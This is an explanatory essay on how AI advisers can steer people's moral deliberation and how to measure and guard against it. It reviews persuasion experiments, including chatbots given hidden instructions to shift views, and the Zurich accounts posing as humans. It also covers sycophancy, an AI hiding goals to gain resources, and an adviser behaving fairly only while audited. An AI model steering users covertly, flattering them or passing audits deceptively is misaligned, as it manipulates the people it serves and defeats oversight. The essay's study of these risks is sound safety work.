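# Safeguards against steering by AI advisers in moral deliberation

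## What does it mean for an AI adviser to steer a deliberation?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person or a group consults while forming a view about what is right or what to do. Today it is usually a chatbot. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) classified about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that in roughly 6% of them users asked what they themselves should do. Ethics was a small category among the nine domains, while health, careers, relationships and money made up three quarters of the total. But questions in other domains, such as whether to leave a partner or report a colleague, are often moral questions too. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant social or emotional dealings with chatbots, which for some included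 advice on important life issues.

Chatbots appeal to people seeking moral advice because they answer at any hour, in private and without visible disapproval, and seem to know nearly everything (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*). In the paper's two surveys of 695 Americans, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). A general habit of asking many sources for moral guidance accounted for most of that link, and a belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. The belief is more worrying here, because a person who takes an adviser for an authority has less reason to check its advice.

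The long reflection, championed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is at the opposite end of the scale from the private dilemma. It is a proposed period in which humanity, after making itself safe from extinction, would work out what is of value before taking irreversible decisions about the far future, such as settling other star systems. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists lengths suggested by various writers, ranging from centuries to millions of years.

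MacAskill wants such a period because confident, intelligent people have so often been wrong, as Aristotle was in thinking slavery justified. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill suggests that AI systems could do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps devise new experiences for them to learn from, while people keep the judgement of right and wrong or hand it over very gradually. He thinks it would be reckless simply to tell a clever AI to find out what is right and then do it. Ord has less AI in mind. Replying to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he writes that he pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools like Wikipedia and theorem provers. On MacAskill's version, AI systems would have considerable room to influence people's decisions because they would supply much of the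 material people use to make them.

In the example used for the rest of this discussion, a government picks a hundred citizens at random and asks them how much weight public policy should give to animal suffering. They answer on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as equal suffering in a human). Over several weekends, each of them can ask an AI adviser questions. The panel's average starts at 30 and ends at 55. Has the adviser steered the panel?

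### Informing, persuading, manipulating, steering

The 25-point change does not by itself show whether the adviser steered the member. Suppose that one member arrives believing that most of the country's hens live outdoors. The adviser gives her official figures showing that most do not, and she goes from 30 to 55. If the figures are right and nothing important is missing, the adviser has informed her, and her change of mind is an improvement by her own standards.

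Now suppose the adviser gives her the same figures but leaves out what better conditions for hens would add to poor families' food bills. If she had known this, she would have settled on 40. She ends at 55 again, and every sentence she read was true. The adviser has steered her, and nobody could discover this from her answers alone or by checking the adviser's sentences one at a time.

Informing means giving people facts and arguments that they can weigh. Persuading means trying to bring them to a conclusion, which an adviser can do honestly, as a barrister does in court. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their ability to weigh reasons, for instance through flattery or invented urgency. Steering includes manipulation but also covers any other way of moving deliberators towards a conclusion for reasons other than the merits of the case, as they would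 judge them with full information. An adviser can steer by presenting a lopsided selection of true facts, even if no one intended it.

Christian Tarsney defines this idea fairly precisely in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). A person is in what he calls semi-ideal conditions if she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had time to deliberate in proportion to the difficulty of the question. Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs.

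For a belief that comes in degrees, let *p* be her starting point, *q* the point she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and *r* the point she reaches after hearing the adviser. The adviser has misled her if |*r* − *q*| is greater than |*p* − *q*|. The same test works on the panel's scale. In the second hen case, *p* is 30, *q* is 40 and *r* is 55, so she began 10 points away from her informed view and finished 15 points away.

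Tarsney leaves intention out of the definition because philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and because an AI that talks voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has any. He also avoids asking what people ought to believe. If the standard were the objectively correct view, a developer or regulator would have to say what that view is, and an AI built to that standard could deceive people for their own good.

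Other definitions look at how the influence works. The definition from Carroll and colleagues, which Tarsney discusses, requires that the AI act as if it were trying to change someone intentionally and covertly. Tarsney answers that advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. Kenton and colleagues count cases in which the AI benefits and the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed. Tarsney replies that a person may sensibly take good advice without deliberating over it. He focuses instead on what people end up believing or choosing.

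That is a reasonable thing to care about, but the test has a gap. Suppose the adviser had left out the food bills and moved the panel member only to 48. She would be 8 points from her informed view instead of 10, so the adviser would pass, even though it had pushed her well beyond where the full case would have left her. An adviser that corrects a good deal of ignorance can have some slant (a consistent tendency to favour certain conclusions) and still pass Tarsney's test, but its influence would count as steering in the wider sense.

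### Reflective equilibrium

On a factual question, we can hope that informed people will converge. A deeper difficulty with *q* is that moral questions have no authoritative answers to check against, and the standard account of how to think about them does not guarantee any.

That account is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between one's judgments about particular cases and the principles one thinks govern them, revising either until they fit together. A panel member may be certain that kicking a dog for fun is wrong, see nothing wrong with intensive pig farming, and believe that equal suffering matters equally whoever feels it. If the pigs suffer as much as the dog, she has to revise at least one of these views. She might condemn the farms, or she might equally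 decide that the principle was too strong.

Tidying up her own opinions gives her only what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium* on encyclopedia.com explains that, for Rawls, she must also consider rival moral theories and the philosophical arguments for and against each. No panel member will read the literature on animal ethics in a few weekends, so the adviser will choose a handful of theories to summarise and the order in which to present them.

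The order may matter a great deal. Rawls did not assume that a person can reach only one equilibrium, and a commenter on Dai's essay argues that slight variants of the same process of reflection can end in vehement disagreement, because "Everything you learn changes you" and frames whatever comes next. Two members who both start at 30 might end at 20 and 70, each with principles that fully match their judgments. So the coherence of a person's views does not prove that nobody steered her.

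It also means that *q* may be a range. If a member with full information and ample time could have settled anywhere between 35 and 60, she might have reached 55 without the adviser, and Tarsney's test cannot show that the adviser misled her. But an adviser that moved all hundred members to the top of their ranges would have decided the panel's recommendation.

### Where steering comes from

The most obvious source of steering is a developer's intention. A company, government or lobby that controls an adviser can train or instruct it to favour an answer, and a meat producers' association and an animal charity would both have a motive to do so. The adviser can steer without lying, by being selective about which truths it tells. Tarsney observes that human societies tolerate this from advertisers and politicians because people are roughly equal in intelligence and have learned to expect it.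 Neither condition necessarily holds with an AI that talks to millions of people at once.

Training can produce a slant that nobody chose. Language models learn from human writing, most of which takes ordinary uses of animals for granted. Tarsney worries that a very powerful AI guided by this century's common sense might cause immense animal suffering for trivial ends. It might also be unable to improve morally as people have, if its designers fix that common sense in its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). He is writing about AIs that act, but the same assumptions could slant an AI's advice. Companies then train their models further to behave well, which could slant the advice the other way.

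Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, pushes different people in different directions. If an AI adviser tells a farmer on the panel that his doubts are sound and tells a vegan that her convictions are sound, the panel's average view may not change even though both become harder to persuade. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations it examined.

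Lastly, an AI might pursue aims of its own. Tarsney is concerned about an AI that hides its goals and talks people into giving it access or resources. A panel on animals would be a more useful target for such an AI if the panel's principles about minds unlike ours were later extended to machines.

### Wei Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts that it would be enough for an adviser to sincerely want to help. He notes that image classifiers work well on pictures like those they were trained on but can fail absurdly on others, including pictures that someone has altered to fool them. He sees no reason to think that human values are more reliable. They may make sense only within the narrow range of situations that people have lived through.

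A well-meaning adviser could lead people out of that range in several ways. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could look for whatever its users like most and find something closer to an addiction. Or, when they ask for help with a hard moral question, it could produce an argument that is extremely convincing but wrong. The panel, for example, might be given an argument about insects or about animals not yet bred that no member could fault, but that none would accept after ten years of thought.

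Other researchers have objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when an argument has led them to a strange conclusion. Dai grants that this check exists and often works against human persuaders, though cults and political manias show that it can fail. He doubts that it would work under much stronger pressure. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values*, a forum comment, adds that it will become increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued without AI, and that ethical systems disagree about whether a given change in values is corruption or improvement.

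Dai's second problem is deliberate attack by AIs that serve other people or themselves. He thinks the attacker has the easier job, because AI systems learn well when success is easy to measure, and an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that as a goal.

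Tarsney takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on informed reflection than away from it, because telling the truth takes no strategy and liars have to keep their stories consistent. He concedes that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice. His argument seems strongest for plain matters of fact, because an adviser could steer a moral deliberation without lying, for example by making the case for one moral theory before the others.

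### How strong an adviser?

Dai and Tarsney could both be right about different advisers. A protection that works well against a clumsy influence may be useless against a subtle one, so each safeguard needs testing against three grades of adviser:

- (a) An accidentally slanted adviser. Nobody is trying to bring the panel to a particular answer or to get round the safeguard, so the slant does not hide when people look for it.
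- (b) A deliberately slanted adviser with roughly human persuasive skill. It, or its owner, can adapt to the safeguard, for instance by giving balanced answers whenever an auditor seems to be asking. An able human opponent can still answer its arguments.
- (c) An adviser far more persuasive than any human. The people who run the safeguard are now among those whom it can persuade.

Much of the evidence about these grades comes from randomised experiments. Researchers assign people by lot either to use an adviser or to join a control group, which does without it or gets something else. Since only chance decides who goes where, a gap between the groups' answers that is too large to be luck must come from the adviser. Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread. If panel members with the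 adviser average 46, those without it average 40, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 6/20, or 0.3 standard deviations. With the usual bell-shaped spread, that would carry someone from the middle of the panel to about the 62nd place in a hundred. (With only fifty people in each group, gaps of four points or so would often arise by luck, so this panel would be too small to settle whether the six points were real.)

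This kind of experiment measures only how far the panel's views moved, so the result would be 0.3 whether the adviser had corrected its factual errors or concealed the costs. To distinguish these cases, Tarsney proposes a third measurement, of the views people endorse after getting as much information and time as anyone can arrange. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale".

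## How can we measure how far an adviser has moved someone?

Researchers can fairly easily measure how far an adviser moves someone's views, even though Tarsney's measurement of fully informed views may not be possible. Suppose a ministry wants to test the animal panel's adviser on volunteers before the panel meets. The standard experiment has five steps.

1. Each volunteer answers the question on the 0–100 scale. Without this record, nobody could tell a person who moved from 30 to 55 from one who arrived at 55.
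2. A computer assigns each volunteer at random either to the adviser or to a chat about something unrelated, such as holidays. If people chose for themselves, the adviser's users might simply be more open to changing their minds. The unrelated chat also rules out any effect of talking to a machine for twenty minutes.
3. Everyone answers the question again.
4. The researchers compare the change in the two groups. Answers drift without any adviser: someone who gives an unusually high number on Saturday will tend to give a more ordinary one on Sunday, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The drift should affect both groups equally, so the comparison removes it.
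5. Some weeks later, everyone answers once more. This separates a lasting change of mind from an argument that was merely fresh in the memory.

The measured effect depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who discussed animals with the adviser to people who had an unrelated chat measures the whole effect of the discussion, including whatever people would have concluded from thinking about animals for twenty minutes on their own. To isolate the effect of the adviser's slant, the ministry would have to compare the adviser with a balanced version of itself.

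Cheaper methods include conversations with simulated users and monitoring of real chat logs. The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* covers several of these methods. Conversations with simulated users can show whether an AI tries to influence people, but only an experiment with real people can establish how far it moves them.

### Moral ratings and value priorities

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a version of this design in which each person served as their own comparison. They recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate eight small wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Examples included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

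After each rating, participants chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot discussed the case and had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. It had to do this by asking questions and raising considerations, such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or the harm he could have foreseen, without revealing which way it was trying to move the rating. For the other four, a chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

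The average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot pushed for severity and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 when it pushed for leniency. The comparison ratings stayed at 5.40. Teng and colleagues put the two effects at 1.58 and 0.74 standard deviations. Two weeks later, 47 people answered again, and the averages had moved a little further, to 4.67 and 6.97. The paper's abstract calls this a strengthening effect, but the further change was small enough to be due to chance. The chats had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted.

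The effect sizes look very large partly because of how the researchers calculated them. The severity figure comes only from ratings that began low, and the leniency figure only from ratings that began high. Ratings within each set lie close together, so dividing by their small spread produces a large effect size. In a pilot, 42 other people rated the same wrongs, and their ratings of a typical wrong had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Dividing by that spread instead gives effects of roughly 0.5 and 0.2.

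A more awkward problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the comparison ratings into high and low ones, and neither set drifted during the session. But over the next fortnight the high comparison ratings fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so part of the gap between them closed. The experiment also didn't include a neutral chat about the same wrong, which might have softened extreme views too. It is decent evidence that a short conversation with a hidden aim can shift moral ratings immediately. It is weak evidence about how much or for how long, because it involved only 53 young people and the severity figure came from just 26 of them.

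An adviser can also move people without any instruction to do so. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a person could take a better-paid job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to act as a "thinking partner", recommend nothing and advocate no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations.

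People who had talked to a model gave more weight than the readers did to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three models moved people in the same direction. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift. Because the third dilemma was new, the researchers could not tell whether people would also have reversed their advice about the second. Even a brief shift could matter a lot for a panel, because members who vote at the end of an afternoon with the adviser do so while the effect is strongest. A second vote a week later would be a simple precaution.

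### Why not just ask people?

The comparison group provides an estimate of what panel members would have thought without the adviser. It would be simpler to ask members whether the adviser had influenced them, but they cannot observe what they would have thought without it, which they would need to know to answer correctly.

The evidence suggests that people's impressions of an adviser are a poor measure of how far it has moved them. Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing. They infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but this goes too far because they never asked whether anyone had noticed an attempt. Rahman and colleagues had people rate the models on seven qualities, including trust, likeability and quality. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far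 people shifted, which is no more than chance could produce. They also cite earlier work on a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Most of its users did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. A company that wanted its chatbot to change people's minds would usually have to wait for them to bring the topic up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can persuade people this way.

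The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then divided 3,160 people at random. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone without conditions). It could do so only when the conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The others used the same chatbot without the instruction. After eight weeks, 632 of the people whose chatbot had no such instruction had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

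The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it. When only a third had seen it after five weeks, they added an economics story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's screens, but the share still reached only 60%.

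That explains only part of the difference. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those it reached was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but moved no further.

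The covert group rated the chatbot slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and were less willing to recommend it. The open conversation scored 1.55 standard deviations above its harmless counterpart on the question about persuasion but changed far more minds, so people can recognize that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded.

Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. So we do not know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

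### Which result applies to a panel?

A deliberating panel is much more like the open conversation. Its members raise the subject themselves because they are there to discuss it. They ask for arguments and follow them up for hours, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for an opening or limit itself to a passing remark. Users also raise the subject themselves when they ask for guidance on a private dilemma. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, while requests for personal guidance made up roughly 6% of conversations in the company's earlier study.

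Unlike the panel, the open conversation had an obvious purpose, whereas a slanted adviser would probably hide its lean. A side experiment on the same platform came closer to that situation. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 users to discuss social media with a chatbot that followed one of two hidden instructions, assigned at random. One version had to argue that social media is good for mental health, volunteer no harms and conceal its lean, while the other had to give both sides.

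The slanted version moved people by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after nine. After eight weeks, however, people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers did not register this experiment in advance, which leaves more room for a chance finding, but it has the right comparison group for isolating the effect of a slant.

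The panel's standard deviation is 20 points, so an effect of 0.17 standard deviations is between 3 and 4 points, 0.36 is about 7, and 0.034 is less than 1. These effects come from short encounters, and several weekends with the adviser might produce larger ones. The effects might also be smaller, since panel members argue with each other too, and Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

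### The dispute over laboratory results

Laboratory results on AI persuasion are striking, but not everyone accepts that they are a good guide. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems now also change more minds than expert human persuaders do in controlled conditions.

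Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, replies that if this ability worked outside the laboratory, we should see its effects. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which gained much of an audience.

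The election result is poor evidence, because many things influence voters and an AI-made advertisement differs from a conversation. The response to the texts is more informative. Hardly anyone answered, but 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) mentions a model that ranked higher on a live forum than in a graded test. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts, some of which posed as people such as a trauma counsellor, did better than about 98% of human users. When OpenAI had contractors grade written arguments by the same model, it reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch suspects that experiments often understate what models can do, partly because ethical researchers will not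 let them lie. He still rates current AI persuasion, broadly understood, somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, because its visible effects on the world are so small.

Much of this disagreement is about attention. Simon thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Unlike the Reddit users, the voters who ignored the texts had not asked for an argument. A panel member has set aside several weekends to hear arguments, so the laboratory figures are the better guide for deliberation, even if they badly overstate how much a chatbot can sway an electorate.

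### What the measurements can catch

If a study has two equal groups and records only each person's final answer, it needs about 16/*d*² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would take roughly 120 people per group, compared with 550 for the hidden slant's 0.17 and 14,000 for the covert campaign's 0.034.

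Accounting for people's earlier answers greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's view on basic income, and the precision of their results suggests that these cut the number of participants they needed to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Even so, the ministry would want around 140 volunteers per group to detect a slant of 0.17. A hundred-member panel split in half could reveal an adviser that argued openly for one side, but would probably miss a concealed slant. The ministry should therefore run the test on separate volunteers beforehand.

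Such a test works best for detecting an accidental slant. Rahman and colleagues found a shift that nobody had asked the models to produce, but only because they measured values as well as advice.

A deliberate manipulator could evade the experiment in several ways. He could keep the push too small to detect, or apply it to a question that the researchers left out. He could also supply a fair adviser for the trial and change it afterwards, which might require only a paragraph of hidden instructions like the one Velez and colleagues used. The ministry can guard against such a change by testing the exact version that the panel uses, and by continuing to test it while the panel sits. An adviser far more persuasive than any human might produce an obvious shift, but researchers would measure it only after people had changed their minds.

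We can't tell whether a shift was warranted from its size, as the hen example showed, or from its direction. Teng and colleagues and Velez and colleagues both had chatbots argue against each person's existing view. The open conversation moved opponents of basic income 0.22 standard deviations towards it and supporters 0.42 away from it. These shifts could mean that a chatbot can talk people into either position, but an honest adviser might produce similar ones by showing each side the arguments it had neglected.

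A larger shift doesn't mean the adviser gave better reasons. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, who built DeliberationBench, a test of AI influence, consider it a central challenge to distinguish beneficial influence from harmful influence.

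## What does deliberation without AI offer as a comparison?

It would be more informative to compare an adviser's users with people who have thought hard about the same question without AI, given good information and plenty of time, than with people who chatted about something else. The latter comparison cannot show whether the adviser improved anyone's views. For the animal panel, the ministry could randomly select another hundred citizens and give them the same weekends and the same question, with human experts in place of the adviser. If the panel with the adviser ends at 55 and the unassisted panel at 40, the ministry would need to explain the 15-point gap.

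Over decades, the same arrangement could reveal drift in moral opinion. If nearly everyone consults similar advisers and their views slowly change, they may see nothing wrong. Finnveden points out in *Project ideas* that ethics has few objective standards of correctness, and that people who have gone down a bad path of deliberation may no longer share our view of which methods to trust. They could compare themselves with a group that never took that path.

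In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano imagines something similar on the scale of the long reflection. AI systems would handle economic and military competition while many people lived recognisable lives and slowly worked out their values, shielded from technology they could not understand. These people could serve as a comparison group, though Christiano did not propose them as one. Wei Dai replied that it is unclear how many people would choose to live that way, and that technologies such as social media have already disrupted how people reason together, so even this group's deliberation would be disturbed from the start.

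### Deliberative polling

The best-developed form of unassisted deliberation is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised at Stanford in the 1980s. It is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly.

1. The organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their views on specific proposals, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour).
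2. Participants read briefing materials that the organisers have vetted for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them.
4. They put questions to experts who take competing positions.
5. They answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt report that organisers have run more than 150 deliberative polls in 50 countries. These polls fall well short of Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but they are a rough substitute that a government can afford.

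### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four of these polls to judge the influence of AI. The polls ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each, and supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics were political (taxes, benefits, climate and voting) and half concerned the design of AI chatbots.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans online. Each person gave their views on one topic's proposals before and after talking to one of six models, all now superseded: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The topic discussions lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone; according to the supplement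 to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only instruction in these discussions was not to reveal their name or maker.

A typical answer moved by 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, but part of that was ordinary variation in people's answers. The researchers were more interested in the direction of the changes, and found that proposals that gained support in the human polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. A match this close would occur by chance alone about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the chatbot ones. The people who talked about travel showed no such match.

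This is mildly reassuring about those six models, which also influenced people in very similar ways. But the match is a tendency across dozens of proposals, and an adviser could fit it and still push people strongly in the wrong direction on one of them. That possibility matters for the animal panel, which has only one question.

Disagreement fell in the human polls but not after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of people's opinions fell by 0.13 points in the human polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the AI conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the human polls and barely changed with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' sycophancy may be responsible, but their analysis does not confirm it.

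The rise in spread was not clearly different from the change in the travel group, so it may not be a real effect. If it is, solitude is a simpler explanation than sycophancy, because participants in the polls met people who disagreed with them, while the chatbot users sat alone. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of solitude, researchers would have to compare groups with an AI adviser to groups without one.

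### A fair process as the standard

People who disagree about taxes will also disagree about which way an adviser should move opinion on them, but they might still agree that balanced briefings and discussion with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. Hewitt and colleagues therefore call their standard procedural. If an AI moves people roughly as a fair process does, they count that in its favour. If it moves people the opposite way, they want someone to find out why.

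Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. A model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, and the score would not reveal it. Training would make this more likely, because it would reward any method that brought people to the known results. They also don't regard a perfect match as ideal. An adviser might have relevant information that the poll's participants never heard, and a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently.

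The standard also depends on who runs the poll. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this with perfect neutrality. If a ministry of agriculture wrote the briefing on animals, the unassisted panel might get a more slanted account than the panel with the adviser.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also shape a deliberation without advising anyone. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top statements.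 The members vote and write criticisms, the system revises the winning statement, and they vote again. The procedure takes about fifteen minutes.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Their opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. So the machine changed what people thought, although its task was only to express what they had in common. Unlike the DeliberationBench chatbots, it narrowed disagreement, which suggests that AI's effect on disagreement depends on the task people give it.

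It is harder to say whether the machine steered anyone. On some topics, different groups shifted in the same direction. Perhaps a fair summary of all sides led them to the same sensible conclusion, or perhaps the machine's wording favoured one side. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Many people would welcome that, but the participants had not asked for it. According to a comment in Communications of the ACM, finding a consensus among people who never speak to each other is not deliberation, because deliberation also has to explore conflicts between values.

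### Is the unassisted answer any better?

Human groups can go wrong without AI, for example through group polarisation, in which people who already lean the same way push each other further in that direction. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated this in Colorado in 2005 by having about sixty people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Nearly every group became more extreme. Deliberative polls reduce this danger by mixing people at random and briefing them on both sides. An unassisted panel drawn from a single group, such as farmers, would lack that mix and be a poor check on an AI adviser.

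Some members also talk far more than others. Tessler and colleagues mention unequal voices as a weakness of citizens' assemblies. One confident vet at a table of eight might move the other seven further than a chatbot would.

A more basic objection is that a good adviser ought to change the panel's answer. If it tells the panel something important about hens that none of the human experts mentioned, the gap between the two panels measures how useful it was. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, goes much further and makes the case for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, arguing that they are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions. Anyone who accepts this would expect the two panels to disagree and would side with the one that had the adviser.

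Deliberation without AI can also reach the wrong answer. A panel of Aristotle's fellow citizens, with plenty of time to deliberate, would probably have approved of slavery. If panels with and without AI reach different answers, the ministry has good reason to look for steering, but it should not assume that the unassisted answer is right.

### Keeping AI out

Members of a panel meant to deliberate without AI may use it anyway. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked online workers to summarise a text and estimated that 33 to 46% of them used a language model. The study was small and the task tedious, but panel members who go home between weekend sessions will have the same temptation.

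If 40% of the unassisted group secretly consult the same adviser, and it affects them as much as it affects the assisted group, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of its true size. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would look like 0.22, and detecting it would take about 340 people per group instead of 120.

Members may also have absorbed a chatbot's views before they arrive. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* reports that nine hundred million people talk with a chatbot every week. Random assignment spreads this earlier influence evenly between the two panels, so the ministry can still measure what its own adviser adds. To measure how much chatbots had already changed both panels' views, it would need records from before people used them, such as the older deliberative polls. But these records go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the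 relevant information had changed within a few years.

A slower problem is moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare it to losing one's sense of direction by relying on satellite navigation. Judging a situation well takes attention and interpretation, and people who leave these to an adviser get less practice. They may act well while they have the adviser, but if they lose access to it, they will go back to their old ways because they never understood the reasons for its advice.

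Experiments on other skills make this plausible. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that AI help made people less persistent and worse at working without it afterwards. In a four-week MIT Media Lab study, 67 people judged whether news items were true, with and without a chatbot, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot. Neither study tested moral judgement. But if Vallor is right, an unassisted panel in 2045 might reason worse than one today, and the adviser would look better by comparison even if it had not improved.

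This is a reason to keep some deliberation free of AI, as practice. A less drastic option is to be selective about tools. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* distinguishes tools that strengthen people's own abilities, such as listening and reasoning about evidence, from tools that do the work for them.

### What a workable baseline would need

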